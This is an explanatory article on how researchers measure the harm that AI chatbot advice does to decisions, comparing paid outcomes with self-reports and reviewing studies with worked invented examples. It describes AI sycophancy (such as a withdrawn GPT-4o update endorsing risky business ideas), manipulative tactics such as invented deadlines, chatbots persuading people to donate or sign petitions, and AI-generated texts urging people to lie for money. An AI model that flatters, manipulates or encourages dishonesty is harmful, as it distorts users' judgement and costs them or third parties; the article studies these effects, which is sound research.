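# Measuring the harm AI advice does to decisions with paid outcomes instead of self-reports

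## What a paid outcome is and how AI advice can harm a decision

In experiments on human decisions, a paid outcome (economists also say "incentivized outcome") is a choice or report that changes what the participant or someone else receives. A self-reported outcome is an answer about beliefs, intentions, trust or feelings that has no effect on payment. Researchers use both to study the effects of AI advice. According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), ChatGPT alone had 1 billion weekly users by 2026. People consult chatbots about money, jobs, medical questions and legal matters. A common worry is that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, and that people then make worse decisions than they would have made alone. The other studies of this effect that Conlon and Schwardmann review measured beliefs and attitudes rather than choices. Paid outcomes let researchers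 estimate how much people lose when the advice worsens their choices.

### One investment, five things to record

In an invented case, Dana joins an online experiment and receives $10, which she may keep or invest in a business venture. The experimenter will draw the venture at random from a file of 100 similar ones, of which 30 succeeded. Success pays $25 and failure pays nothing. Dana reads a description of this type of venture but does not learn the success rate. She says she leans towards investing and talks it over with a chatbot. The chatbot agrees, and she invests.

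The investment returns 0.30 × $25 = $7.50 on average, $2.50 less than Dana would have had by keeping her money. A researcher could record at least five things about the episode.

| What the researcher records | In Dana's case | Is it a paid outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "60% likely to succeed" | No, unless a payment rule rewards accuracy |
| Trust in the chatbot | 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 | No |
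| Intention | "I would back more ventures like this" | No |
| Actual choice | Puts in the $10 | Yes |
| Money lost | $10 if the venture fails | It is the payment itself, which depends on the choice and on luck |

These answers are still self-reports even if participants get a fee for taking part. If Dana also gets $3 for showing up, she gets it whatever number she ticks for trust. The fee lacks what the economist Vernon Smith called "saliency". For a reward to be salient, it has to depend on the participant's action, and the participant has to know and understand how (Healy 2026, *ExpEcon Methods* lecture slides).

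The reward need not be cash, though. *The Method of Experimental Economics* (Croson, 2005) describes a study of how people value environmental damage. The researchers brought a baby tree into the laboratory, and the participant had to chop it down if the damage was to occur. That choice had a real consequence, so it meets the definition.

### Sycophancy and manipulation

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in 2025 after users noticed that it would endorse even a risky business idea. The article also describes how researchers at MIT distinguish numerical from verbal sycophancy. Numerical sycophancy shifts the content of an answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, while verbal sycophancy is flattery and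 reassurance in the wording.

Suppose the chatbot would normally put the venture's chances at 35%. If it answers 55% because Dana has just guessed 60%, the sycophancy is numerical. If it answers 35% and compliments her eye for business, the sycophancy is only verbal, and Dana still gets an estimate that her guess didn't influence.

Some sycophancy involves no factual claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. Such a reply can even contradict the user. If someone confesses to having done wrong, an AI might reply that they did what was right for them, which is probably what they hoped to hear.

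Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion gives the person facts and reasons to weigh. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are arranged. They treat deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a type of manipulation. If the venture's promoter ran Dana's chatbot, and the chatbot invented a deadline two minutes away so that she wouldn't stop to think, that would be manipulation, whereas telling her how often similar ventures succeed would be rational persuasion.

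The main difference between the two concepts is that a sycophantic chatbot goes along with the user's leaning, whatever it is, while a manipulative one steers the user towards a goal that someone else may have set. The boundary is not sharp, and DarkBench, one of the benchmarks that Akbulut and colleagues review, counts sycophancy among manipulative design patterns.

### Influence, error and harm

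Dana leaned towards the venture, the chatbot agreed, and she invested. These facts alone don't show that the chatbot hurt her.

One missing piece is influence, meaning that the advice changed the choice. Dana might have invested without the chat, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to a treatment group, which receives the advice, or a control group, which does not, and compare the averages. Suppose each group contains 100 people who lean towards investing, and 80 invest after the chat while 60 invest without it. The chat has raised the investment rate by 20 percentage points. This is a net figure (the chatbot may have talked 30 people into the venture and 10 out of it), and it does not show whether the chat changed Dana's choice.

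The tone of the conversation is a poor substitute for this comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot measurably favoured each user's initial leaning, but on average it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together.

A choice is an error if it is worse by a stated standard. By the standard of average payoff, everyone who invests in Dana's venture makes an error, including the 60 people in the control group who never spoke to the chatbot. Researchers need to state the standard because people's tastes differ. A risk-averse person, for instance, prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. If 44 of the 100 ventures had succeeded, investing would return $11 on average, but a risk-averse person could sensibly keep the $10. Some decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger, have no agreed right answer. A researcher can still measure how advice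 influences these decisions, but needs a further argument before calling the new choice an error.

Harm means that the person, or someone else, is worse off. Dana's venture has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it does, she leaves with $25 and her error has done her no financial harm. An error can also harm someone who took no part in the conversation. If Dana were investing another participant's $10, her own payment would be the same whether or not the venture succeeded, and the other participant would bear any loss.

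Decision harm is the loss advice causes by making a decision worse than it would have been under a stated comparison condition. In the example, the chat leads an extra 20 people in every 100 into a choice that costs $2.50 on average, so the decision harm is 0.20 × $2.50 = $0.50 per advised person. If the chat had instead cut the number of investors from 60 to 40 in every 100, the same calculation would give a benefit of $0.50 per advised person. The calculation uses average payoffs rather than participants' actual losses because lucky draws could make bad advice look good.

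Published measures do not always establish harm. Akbulut and colleagues define "outcome harm" much as above, as a change in belief or behaviour that is caused by manipulation and is against the person's own interest. But their proxy for it is the change in beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group, which is a measure of influence in the terms used here. They note that ordinary persuasion may account for part of that change.

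They also argue that manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect a person's capacity to deliberate. On this view, the fake deadline would have wronged Dana even if it had rushed her into an excellent investment, and the payment records would not show it. Decision harm is only part of what people object to in manipulation.

### Why economists pay, and why many psychologists do not

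Dana loses nothing if her trust rating is inaccurate, so she may have chosen 6 to be polite to the researchers or to look like a good judge of advice, or she may have clicked without reading. Economists also have a theoretical reason for caution. Croson points out that their theories predict what people will do when they face given payoffs, not what people will say they would do. Many economists dismiss unpaid explanations as "cheap talk", but Croson treats them as data to interpret, with honest reporting and impression management among the possible motives.

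Some evidence supports the caution. In another *ExpEcon Methods* lecture, Healy (2025) cites studies in which people who were not paid for their probability reports tended to give convenient values such as 50% or 100%. He also cites a review that found that higher payments reduce noise and make people less inclined to present themselves as generous or bold. An unpaid version of Dana's experiment might therefore overstate how many people would invest, with or without a chatbot.

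The practice of paying participants for their choices owes much to *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976), which set out "induced value theory". Under this theory, the experimenter attaches real money to each action and so controls, at least roughly, what participants are trying to achieve. Smith accepted that people can play along with imaginary profits but warned, in a passage that Gneezy quotes in *Experimental methods*, that such values are "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs". Payment then became a rule. *Experimental practices in economics* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2001) cites a search of the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 that found no experiment without performance-based pay.

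Psychologists never adopted that rule. Hertwig and Ortmann examined 186 studies from a leading journal on decision-making and found that 48 (26%) used financial incentives, though all of them could have. One reason is that psychologists tend to presume participants are cooperative and want to do well. Another is that many psychological questions have no standard of optimal behaviour to pay for. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked people who had discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends. These questions have no obvious correct answer. Payment can also worsen performance. Gneezy describes an experiment in which people who received a small payment for solving IQ questions did worse than people who received none.

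So paying is not always better. The case for it is strongest when the question is how much people lose, as it is with decision harm. A paid choice measures that loss in dollars, and no one knows how to convert a point on a trust scale into dollars.

The payment rule also has to be incentive compatible, which means that a participant does best by answering truthfully, given stated assumptions about preferences. It is easy to choose a rule that fails this condition. Suppose the experimenter pays Dana 10 cents for every percentage point that she assigns to the outcome that occurs. She believes that success is 60% likely. If she reports 60%, she can expect 0.6 × $6 + 0.4 × $4 = $5.20. If she reports 100%, she can expect 0.6 × $10 = $6, so she earns more on average by exaggerating.

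Her decision about the venture doesn't have this problem, because she makes one choice and gets what she chose. According to a theorem that Healy presents in *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, paying each person for a single choice is the only design that is incentive compatible without assumptions about how people rank combinations of payments. An experimenter who wants several paid answers from the same person therefore has to make some assumption of this kind.

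### Paying for beliefs

Dana's choice alone does not show how likely she thought success was, or whether the chatbot changed her mind about it. Researchers use three kinds of methods to pay people for reporting their beliefs. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the reported probability and what then happens. If the rule is proper, participants get the highest expected score by reporting their true belief. In lottery-based methods, participants choose between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize with a known chance, such as "$10 if the venture succeeds" or "$10 with probability 40%", in the style of Healy's examples in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*. Researchers infer the belief from the known chance at which the participant switches. In bets, participants risk money on being right. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) traces this idea to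 the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926.

Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, survey such techniques and conclude that the beliefs they produce are meaningful, despite some problems. Three difficulties are common. The first is hedging, which means answering one paid question to insure against losing on another. If Dana earns money both from the venture and from an accurate forecast, she can invest and then forecast failure, so that she still gets paid for the forecast if the venture fails. Risk attitudes also distort reports, since a risk-averse person may report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, to even out the payment across outcomes. Finally, the stakes, meaning the difference in payment between a good and a bad decision, are often too small to make thinking hard worth the participant's effort.

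## Deciding whether participants' own reports are enough

Paying participants based on the outcomes of their decisions costs more than adding a question to a survey, and it brings its own difficulties. The survey question is sometimes enough, depending on what the researcher wants to know and how closely people's unpaid answers match what they do when something is at stake. Economists have studied this match for decades, and there is now some evidence from studies of chatbots too.

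### Ratings after a quarrel

Much of the evidence that sycophancy distorts people's judgement comes from self-reports. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US and preregistered their analysis plans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that affirmed their actions or disapproved of them.

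Participants then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated difference that the sycophantic version made.

| Question | Imagined dilemmas (two experiments) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 and +0.68 | +0.45 |
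| Wish to return to the adviser | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

These effects are sizeable, but every answer is a self-report, and participants who said they were willing to apologise did not have to do it. The closest thing to a measure of behaviour was an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. After non-sycophantic replies, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. That gap is large, but participants wrote the letters for researchers, so the letters don't show whether they would actually apologise to the other person.

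The reports also disagreed with one another. In one experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants trusted the adviser more and rated the reply more highly, but it swayed their judgement of the quarrel no more than the same reply labelled as AI. Using trust to measure influence would therefore have given the wrong result.

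A separate problem is that the non-sycophantic chatbot disapproved of the user, so the differences in the table could come from endorsement making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 1,099 people that used a neutral chatbot for comparison. After a single conversation, the sycophantic version did not lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. The questions were different, so this result doesn't contradict the table, but it suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the differences. Paying participants would not have separated the two effects, and payment doesn't separate them in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment either, unless the comparison is right.

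### Better ratings, similar donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and a paid decision from the same people. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. If they won, the experimenters would carry out the split. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person. The published statistics imply groups of 144, 150 and 129.

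| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% confidence interval | £21.9 to £29.7 | £24.5 to £32.2 | £26.2 to £34.5 |
| Trustworthiness rating | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| "How convincing was the advice?" | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| "How much did the advice change your mind?" | 2.92 | 2.43 | – |
| Chats in which the adviser affirmed the user's plan | 87% | 47% | – |

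People rated the AI far higher, by 0.92 standard deviations (*d*) for trustworthiness and 0.91 for how convincing the advice was, which are large gaps by the usual conventions. No two groups differed significantly in how much they donated. The group advised by the AI gave £2.5 less than the other advice group, or about 0.1 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly £8 less to £3 more. Even £8 is only a third of a standard deviation, so whatever the ratings captured, it did not carry over to donations at anything like the same size.

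One possible reason is that the AI and human advisers recommended similar donations. When they named a figure, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. A participant can sincerely find the AI more convincing and still donate the same amount as they would have after talking to a less impressive human. The ratings may accurately reflect which adviser people preferred, but they were poor predictors of which adviser would change the donation.

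When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Its recommendations in conversation were much closer to what users had in mind. A researcher who tested only the model's own choices would have predicted that its advice would push users strongly towards generosity.

### What the donation result can rule out

It would be easy to read the donations as proof that talking to the chatbot did no harm. The numbers do not support that.

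The spread of the donations is the place to start. The 95% interval for the AI group extends £3.9 on each side of the mean, which for 144 people implies a standard deviation of about £24. The other two groups give nearly the same figure. The standard error of the difference between the AI group and the group without advice is therefore

£24 × √(1/144 + 1/129) ≈ £2.9.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). With a standard error of £2.9, that is about £8, or 0.34 standard deviations, which is more than a quarter of what people gave without advice. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

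The observed difference was £4.6 less with the AI, with a 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more. If the true effect were £4.6, a study of this size would have about a one in three chance of finding it significant, and the usual 80% chance would require around 430 people per group. Maier and colleagues also computed a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured no effect over an effect by 2.4 to 1, which is weak evidence.

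The comparison between the two kinds of adviser is more precise because both groups named a provisional, non-binding donation before the chat, which predicted their final donation very well. Adjusting for it removes about two thirds of the variance and lowers the detectable difference to roughly £4.4, but the difference between the groups was still not significant. The group without advice never named a provisional figure, so the same adjustment cannot be used for the more important comparison, between advice and no advice. Advised participants therefore differed from the others both in talking to an adviser and in naming a figure beforehand.

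Even a more precise estimate would not have shown whether the advice did harm, because there is no correct amount to give to charity and a lower donation is not in itself a worse decision. The averages also hide some large individual changes. Two participants who talked to the AI cut their donations by £96 and £73. Among those who talked to human advisers, two cut theirs by £97 and £56, and one gave £72 more.

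Maier and colleagues also had not asked their chatbot to change the donation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with a chat about something else, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 points. The two results are hard to compare directly because these participants were giving away part of a pound they already had, while those in Maier and colleagues' study had a chance of £97, at odds that were not reported. But the donations show that a short conversation can change what people do with real money, so a null result for ordinary advice gives little reassurance about a chatbot instructed to persuade.

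### Ranking chatbots by attitudes or by actions

Researchers often want to know which version of a chatbot has the most influence, and unpaid answers look especially risky for this purpose. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 people in the UK about real petitions. They measured support for the petition on a 7-point scale and recorded whether people then signed it with their name and email address.

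The conversations increased both support and signing. An attitude survey would therefore have correctly shown that the AI had some effect, but it would have been a bad guide to which AI had a larger one. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a second study. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for producing signatures (16.2 percentage points, against 23.7 for a strategy that combined them all).

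Correlations across 15 and eight points are very uncertain, and noise in the estimated effects pulls them towards zero, so neither figure excludes a moderate positive relationship. More persuasive evidence comes from how much people said they had learned, which closely predicted the effect on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not predict the effect on signing at all. The effects on attitudes were also concentrated among people who had not supported the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who already had. Changing someone's mind may therefore be different from getting a sympathiser to act.

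### What people say they would pay

Economists call the gap between stated and real values "hypothetical bias". The classic case is a survey that asks how much people would pay for something when they won't actually have to pay. *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled 29 studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3.

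That widely known figure makes the problem look more uniform than it is. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues kept only studies that measured stated and real values with the same method. Across the resulting 83 comparisons, the average ratio of stated to real value was 2.60, but the median was 1.35, because a few very large ratios, the highest above 25, pull up the average. The bias also grew with the amount. Murphy and colleagues estimated almost no overstatement at a stated $10 and a factor of 2 at $32.50. In health research, Kanya et al. (2019) found stated values 3.2 times as high as real ones on average, while their pooled estimate was 1.79. Researchers have no standard factor by which to divide unpaid answers to correct them.

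For experiments on advice, though, an exaggerated answer is not necessarily a problem. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, distinguishes bias in the level of an answer from bias in the effect of a treatment. Dana's investment shows the difference. Suppose that out of every 100 people, these numbers invest:

| | Without the chat | With the chat | Apparent effect |
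|---|---|---|---|
| Real money | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Unpaid, case A | 75 | 95 | +20 |
| Unpaid, case B | 85 | 85 | 0 |

In both unpaid cases, removing the money adds 15 investors on average. In case A the researcher still gets the right effect, because people exaggerate equally with and without the chat. In case B the effect vanishes. What matters is

(unpaid with chat − unpaid without) − (paid with chat − paid without),

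which is 0 in case A and −20 in case B. A researcher can estimate it only by randomising both the chat and the payment, which takes four groups.

Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied both payment and a treatment. In one, people divided money with a stranger. Those playing for imaginary money gave away 9.3 percentage points more than those playing for real money. The effect of describing the task as giving rather than taking was also 9.5 points lower with imaginary money, though this estimate is imprecise and just short of conventional significance. In the other two experiments, on yogurt purchases and numerical guesses, the lack of payment shifted the answers without detectably changing the treatment effect. Fitzgerald concludes that economists should keep paying, since a researcher cannot know in advance whether the lack of payment will change the treatment effect. Unpaid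 answers can still be useful for comparing groups. If Cheng and colleagues' participants all overstated their willingness to apologise by the same amount, the difference between the groups would still be right.

### Following advice and gaining from it

Some studies ask people what they did instead of what they would do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, a difference of 16 points.

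Luettgau and colleagues compared the groups as randomised and found that discussing a personal issue left people slightly worse off immediately afterwards and no different from the control group at follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice rated it about a point higher on a 5-point scale, and their well-being had improved more, but the same was true of people who had followed advice about their hobbies. Every measure was a self-report, and random assignment made it possible to see that comparing people by whether they followed the advice gave a misleading answer about whether it worked.

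Nobody checked whether participants in the study had done what they said, a weakness that payment or observation might have helped with. The researchers acknowledge that people may misremember or give the answer that seems expected. A researcher could verify that someone followed advice to book an appointment, but it would be harder to verify that they had been more patient with their partner. The study also found no benefit over a chat about hobbies, which is a weaker finding than harm, and the researchers had filtered out potentially harmful messages before participants saw them.

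### What payment cannot reach

Experimenters can only base payment on outcomes they can check. They can't check whether a person feels lonely, and if they paid for low loneliness, participants would report low loneliness. Other harms appear only after participants have been paid. Regret over leaving a job, for example, may take years. Ethics also limits which decisions can be tested. Cheng and colleagues deliberately had participants recall relatively minor conflicts to spare them distress, and no responsible researcher would risk someone's marriage to test a chatbot's advice. Even where payment is possible, it can change the behavior being measured, since a participant offered $5 to apologize may do it for the money.

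The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows what researchers would miss without self-reports. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with one of three chatbots or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference was small, and the measure was exploratory. But the time they spent with other people did not change, so researchers who measured only that time would have missed the difference in satisfaction. The participants also came to feel nearly as understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. If that is a harm, it is a harm to their experience, and their own reports are the best available source of evidence about it.

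Distress is similar. Luettgau and colleagues used short questionnaires for depression and anxiety with established clinical thresholds, which give a score a meaning that a rating of "4 out of 7" lacks. They could then count how many people crossed the thresholds, and the rates were much the same in every group.

Asking participants again months later also makes their reports more credible. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in the other experiments from the project with the fundraisers, asking participants about their political attitudes again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 but was still detectable. They argue that inattention or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts that long.

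### Choosing a measure

| What the researcher wants to know | What to use |
|---|---|
| How much money or accuracy people lose by taking the advice | A paid outcome |
| Which of several chatbots changes behaviour most | A paid outcome or another real action, measured for every version |
| Whether people feel distressed, lonely or misunderstood | Reports on established scales, with a randomised control group and a later follow-up |
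| Whether people regret a major life decision | Reports, months or years later |
| Whether people make up after a quarrel | Both: stated willingness, and a real act such as sending the letter |
| Whether people come to depend on the chatbot | Both: the wish to return, and whether they choose it when they have to give something up |
| Why people took bad advice | Both: the paid decision, and ratings of the adviser |

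When a study uses both self-reports and paid decisions, it is usually safer to measure the paid decision first. Asking people whether the adviser seemed trustworthy may prompt them to reconsider advice they would otherwise have taken.

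## Defining a worse decision and choosing the comparison

To calculate how much AI advice harms decisions, a researcher has to choose a standard for when one decision is worse than another and a condition to compare against. Both choices involve judgement, and either can turn a measured loss into a gain.

### When a choice counts as worse

A worse decision is easiest to define when the question has a verifiable answer. If an experimenter pays $5 for naming the larger of two cities, and a chatbot talks someone out of the right answer, that person has lost $5. Using this standard requires assuming only that the answer key is correct and that the participant would rather have the money. It works well for facts and arithmetic, but many of the questions people bring to chatbots, such as whether to leave a job, have no answer key. For a gamble like Dana's, average payoff can replace the answer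 key, but this requires an assumption about how people should feel about risk.

A dominated option pays less than some other option in every possible outcome, so a researcher can call it the worse choice without knowing the person's beliefs or appetite for risk. If two savings accounts differ only in that one charges a $2 fee, the account with the fee leaves the saver $2 poorer whatever happens to interest rates. This assumes that the saver cares only about their own payment. Someone who chooses the account with the fee as a gift to an adviser who earns a commission on it has not made a mistake. A more serious limitation is that real options rarely differ in price alone, and paying $2 more for better service is not an error. Dominance also only ranks the options, and the difference between them may be a fraction of a penny.

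Where tastes can reasonably differ, a researcher can measure a participant's own preference before the advice. Suppose Dana is shown the odds and chooses $10 for sure over a 30% chance of $25. If she then talks to the chatbot and puts $10 into a venture that offers the same gamble, she has gone against her own preference, and the researcher hasn't had to assume how much risk she should accept. If earlier paid choices showed that the gamble was worth $6 to her, her error cost $4 by her own valuation.

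This standard assumes that Dana had a settled preference and that the chatbot gave her no good reason to change it, but either assumption could be wrong. Some people answer differently when they face the same choice twice, so a control group has to choose twice as well. Advice is also sometimes supposed to change people's minds. A user who switches funds after a chatbot points out a hidden fee has departed from an earlier choice but is better off.

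The measurement taken before the advice must capture what Dana wants, such as how much risk she will bear, rather than which option she leans towards. This matters especially in studies of sycophancy. If the researcher records only her preferred option and counts any later departure from it as harm, a sycophantic chatbot that agrees with her will keep her on her plan, and the study will find no harm however bad the plan was. An honest chatbot that talked her out of it would look worse.

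### Losses to other people

To count losses to third parties, a researcher has to identify who loses and assume the loss matters even if the decision-maker gains from it.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) studied advice to lie. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number, which would average 3.5 if everyone were honest. They paid a random tenth of the participants 50p per point reported. Most participants first read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. People had written some of the texts, and GPT-J, a now very dated language model, had generated the rest. The table gives the results for participants who did not know whether a person or GPT-J had written their text.

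| Advice | Average report | Excess over honest reporting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 24p |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 21p |
| To be honest, from the AI | 4.00 | 25p |
| To lie, from a person | 4.58 | 54p |
| To lie, from the AI | 4.59 | 55p |

The AI's advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 points compared with no advice, a difference worth about 30p to each of the one in ten participants who were paid. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Telling participants whether a person or an AI had written the text made no difference either.

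Whether the corrupting advice was a benefit or a loss depends on whose payoff the researcher counts. Participants gained 30p, but the money came from the research budget, so the advice caused a loss of the same size by the third-party standard. Only the participants saw their dice, so no one else can identify the individual liars. The standard still works for group averages, because chance determines the average an honest group would report.

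*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used a charity as the losing party, which readers may find more sympathetic than a research budget. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points with nothing for a carbon-offsetting charity, and keeping 60 points with 40 for the charity. At £4 per 100 points, anyone whom advice moved from the generous option to the selfish one would gain £1.60, and the charity would lose £1.60. The total is £4 in both cases, so adding up everyone's payoffs would show no harm. To call the change harmful, a researcher needs a further premise, perhaps that the money does more good at the charity.

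The experiment cannot show how often advice has this effect. The 60 decision-makers were spread across five advice conditions, and their main role was to give 633 evaluators something to judge. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker. Evaluators spent an average of 5.27 points punishing selfish choices and 1.96 punishing generous ones.

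Paying to punish someone is more convincing evidence of disapproval than a free rating, but disapproval is a poor measure of the size of a loss. Although the charity was £1.60 worse off in each case, the evaluators spent 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.34 on those who had followed selfish advice and 6.12 on those who had ignored generous advice.

### The harm formula and its baseline

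Once the researcher has chosen a standard and decided whose payoffs count, the calculation is a subtraction:

decision harm = average payoff under the comparison condition − average payoff under advice

A negative result is a benefit. With two options, the shorter calculation used earlier for Dana's venture often works:

decision harm = (share choosing the better option in the comparison − share choosing it under advice) × loss from choosing the worse option

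Multiplying the average shift in choices by the average loss can mislead if the loss varies from person to person. If the advice mostly sways people with little to lose, for example, this method overstates the harm. It is safer to calculate the expected payoff of each participant's choice and then average those payoffs.

The comparison condition, or baseline, matters at least as much. In another invented run of Dana's experiment, 50% of people invest after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Investing costs $2.50 on average, so the group's average payoff is $10 − 0.50 × $2.50 = $8.75. The researcher has also run five other groups.

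| Comparison condition | Investors per 100 | Average payoff | Harm from the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from another participant | 70 | $8.25 | −$0.50 |
| No advice | 60 | $8.50 | −$0.25 |
| Neutral chatbot that sets out both sides and recommends nothing | 40 | $9.00 | $0.25 |
| Less sycophantic chatbot | 30 | $9.25 | $0.50 |
| Printed card with the success rate | 20 | $9.50 | $0.75 |

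The people who used the sycophantic chatbot behave identically in every row. They did 25 cents better than people who decided alone and 50 cents worse than people who used a less agreeable version of the same chatbot. These results are compatible, since the chatbot may have taught its users something useful about ventures while agreeing with them too readily.

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing with no advice makes sense if the question is whether people would decide better without the chatbot. The difference then includes the effects of everything that comes with a chat, such as extra facts and extra time spent on the decision. This comparison can also make the chatbot look better than it should, since people without one might search the web or ask a friend instead of deciding unaided.

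The natural way to measure the harm done by sycophancy itself is to compare a chatbot with a less sycophantic version of the same chatbot. This comparison is also the most useful one for a developer, who can change how readily a model agrees but can't stop people from asking for advice. Ideally, the two versions would have the same factual knowledge, write at the same length and differ only in how readily they agree. That is hard to arrange, as Cheng and colleagues' disapproving comparison chatbot showed. A chatbot that recommends nothing doesn't push users either way, but an honest adviser would not stay neutral if one option were plainly worse.

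Giving the comparison group static information instead of a conversation helps show what the chat adds to the facts or takes away from them, which is why researchers at Google DeepMind used static cards in their work on manipulation. The comparison is fair only if the card and the chatbot supply the same facts. In the invented example, the card gives the success rate. If the chatbot did not have that number, part of the 75-cent difference is due to the missing information rather than to sycophancy.

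Human advice is the relevant baseline if chatbots are replacing human advisers, but the comparison depends heavily on which humans give the advice. A stranger on a survey website, a professional and a friend with money in the venture could each give different advice.

So many comparisons are defensible that a researcher who picks one after seeing the data can choose almost freely whether to report harm or benefit. Naming the main comparison in advance prevents this.

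### Two funds, one of them always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built an experiment around a dominated option and included several of these baselines. Each investor received 100 units of experimental currency (ECU) in each of six periods, with 400 ECU worth £1. They first chose an amount *x*, from 15 to 100 ECU, to invest in an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

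Only after fixing *x* did investors see the exact fees of two funds that tracked this same index, and choose between them.

| | Fee on each purchase | Fee on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 2 ECU | 9% |
| Fund B | 6 ECU | 3% |

It looks like a trade-off, but for any given *x* it is not one. Let *G* be the amount that an investor would have at the end, before the final fee, from putting 1 ECU into the index in every period. *G* depends on how the index moves, but it is the same for both funds. The investor's final holdings are therefore

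Fund A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G*

Fund B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G*

Subtracting A from B gives

(0.97*x* − 5.82 − 0.91*x* + 1.82) × *G* = (0.06*x* − 4) × *G*

Since *G* is always positive, only *x* determines which fund pays more. The funds pay the same when *x* = 4 / 0.06, or about 66.7. Investors could choose only whole numbers, so Fund A is better up to 66 and Fund B from 67 up, whatever the index does. The flat purchase fee matters most for small investments, and the percentage matters most for large ones.

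An optimist and a pessimist who have both chosen *x* = 100 should therefore pick the same fund. No choice of *x* counts as worse, because people can reasonably set it according to their taste for risk. Participants fixed *x* before receiving the advice, so an adviser could not change the right answer by talking someone into investing more.

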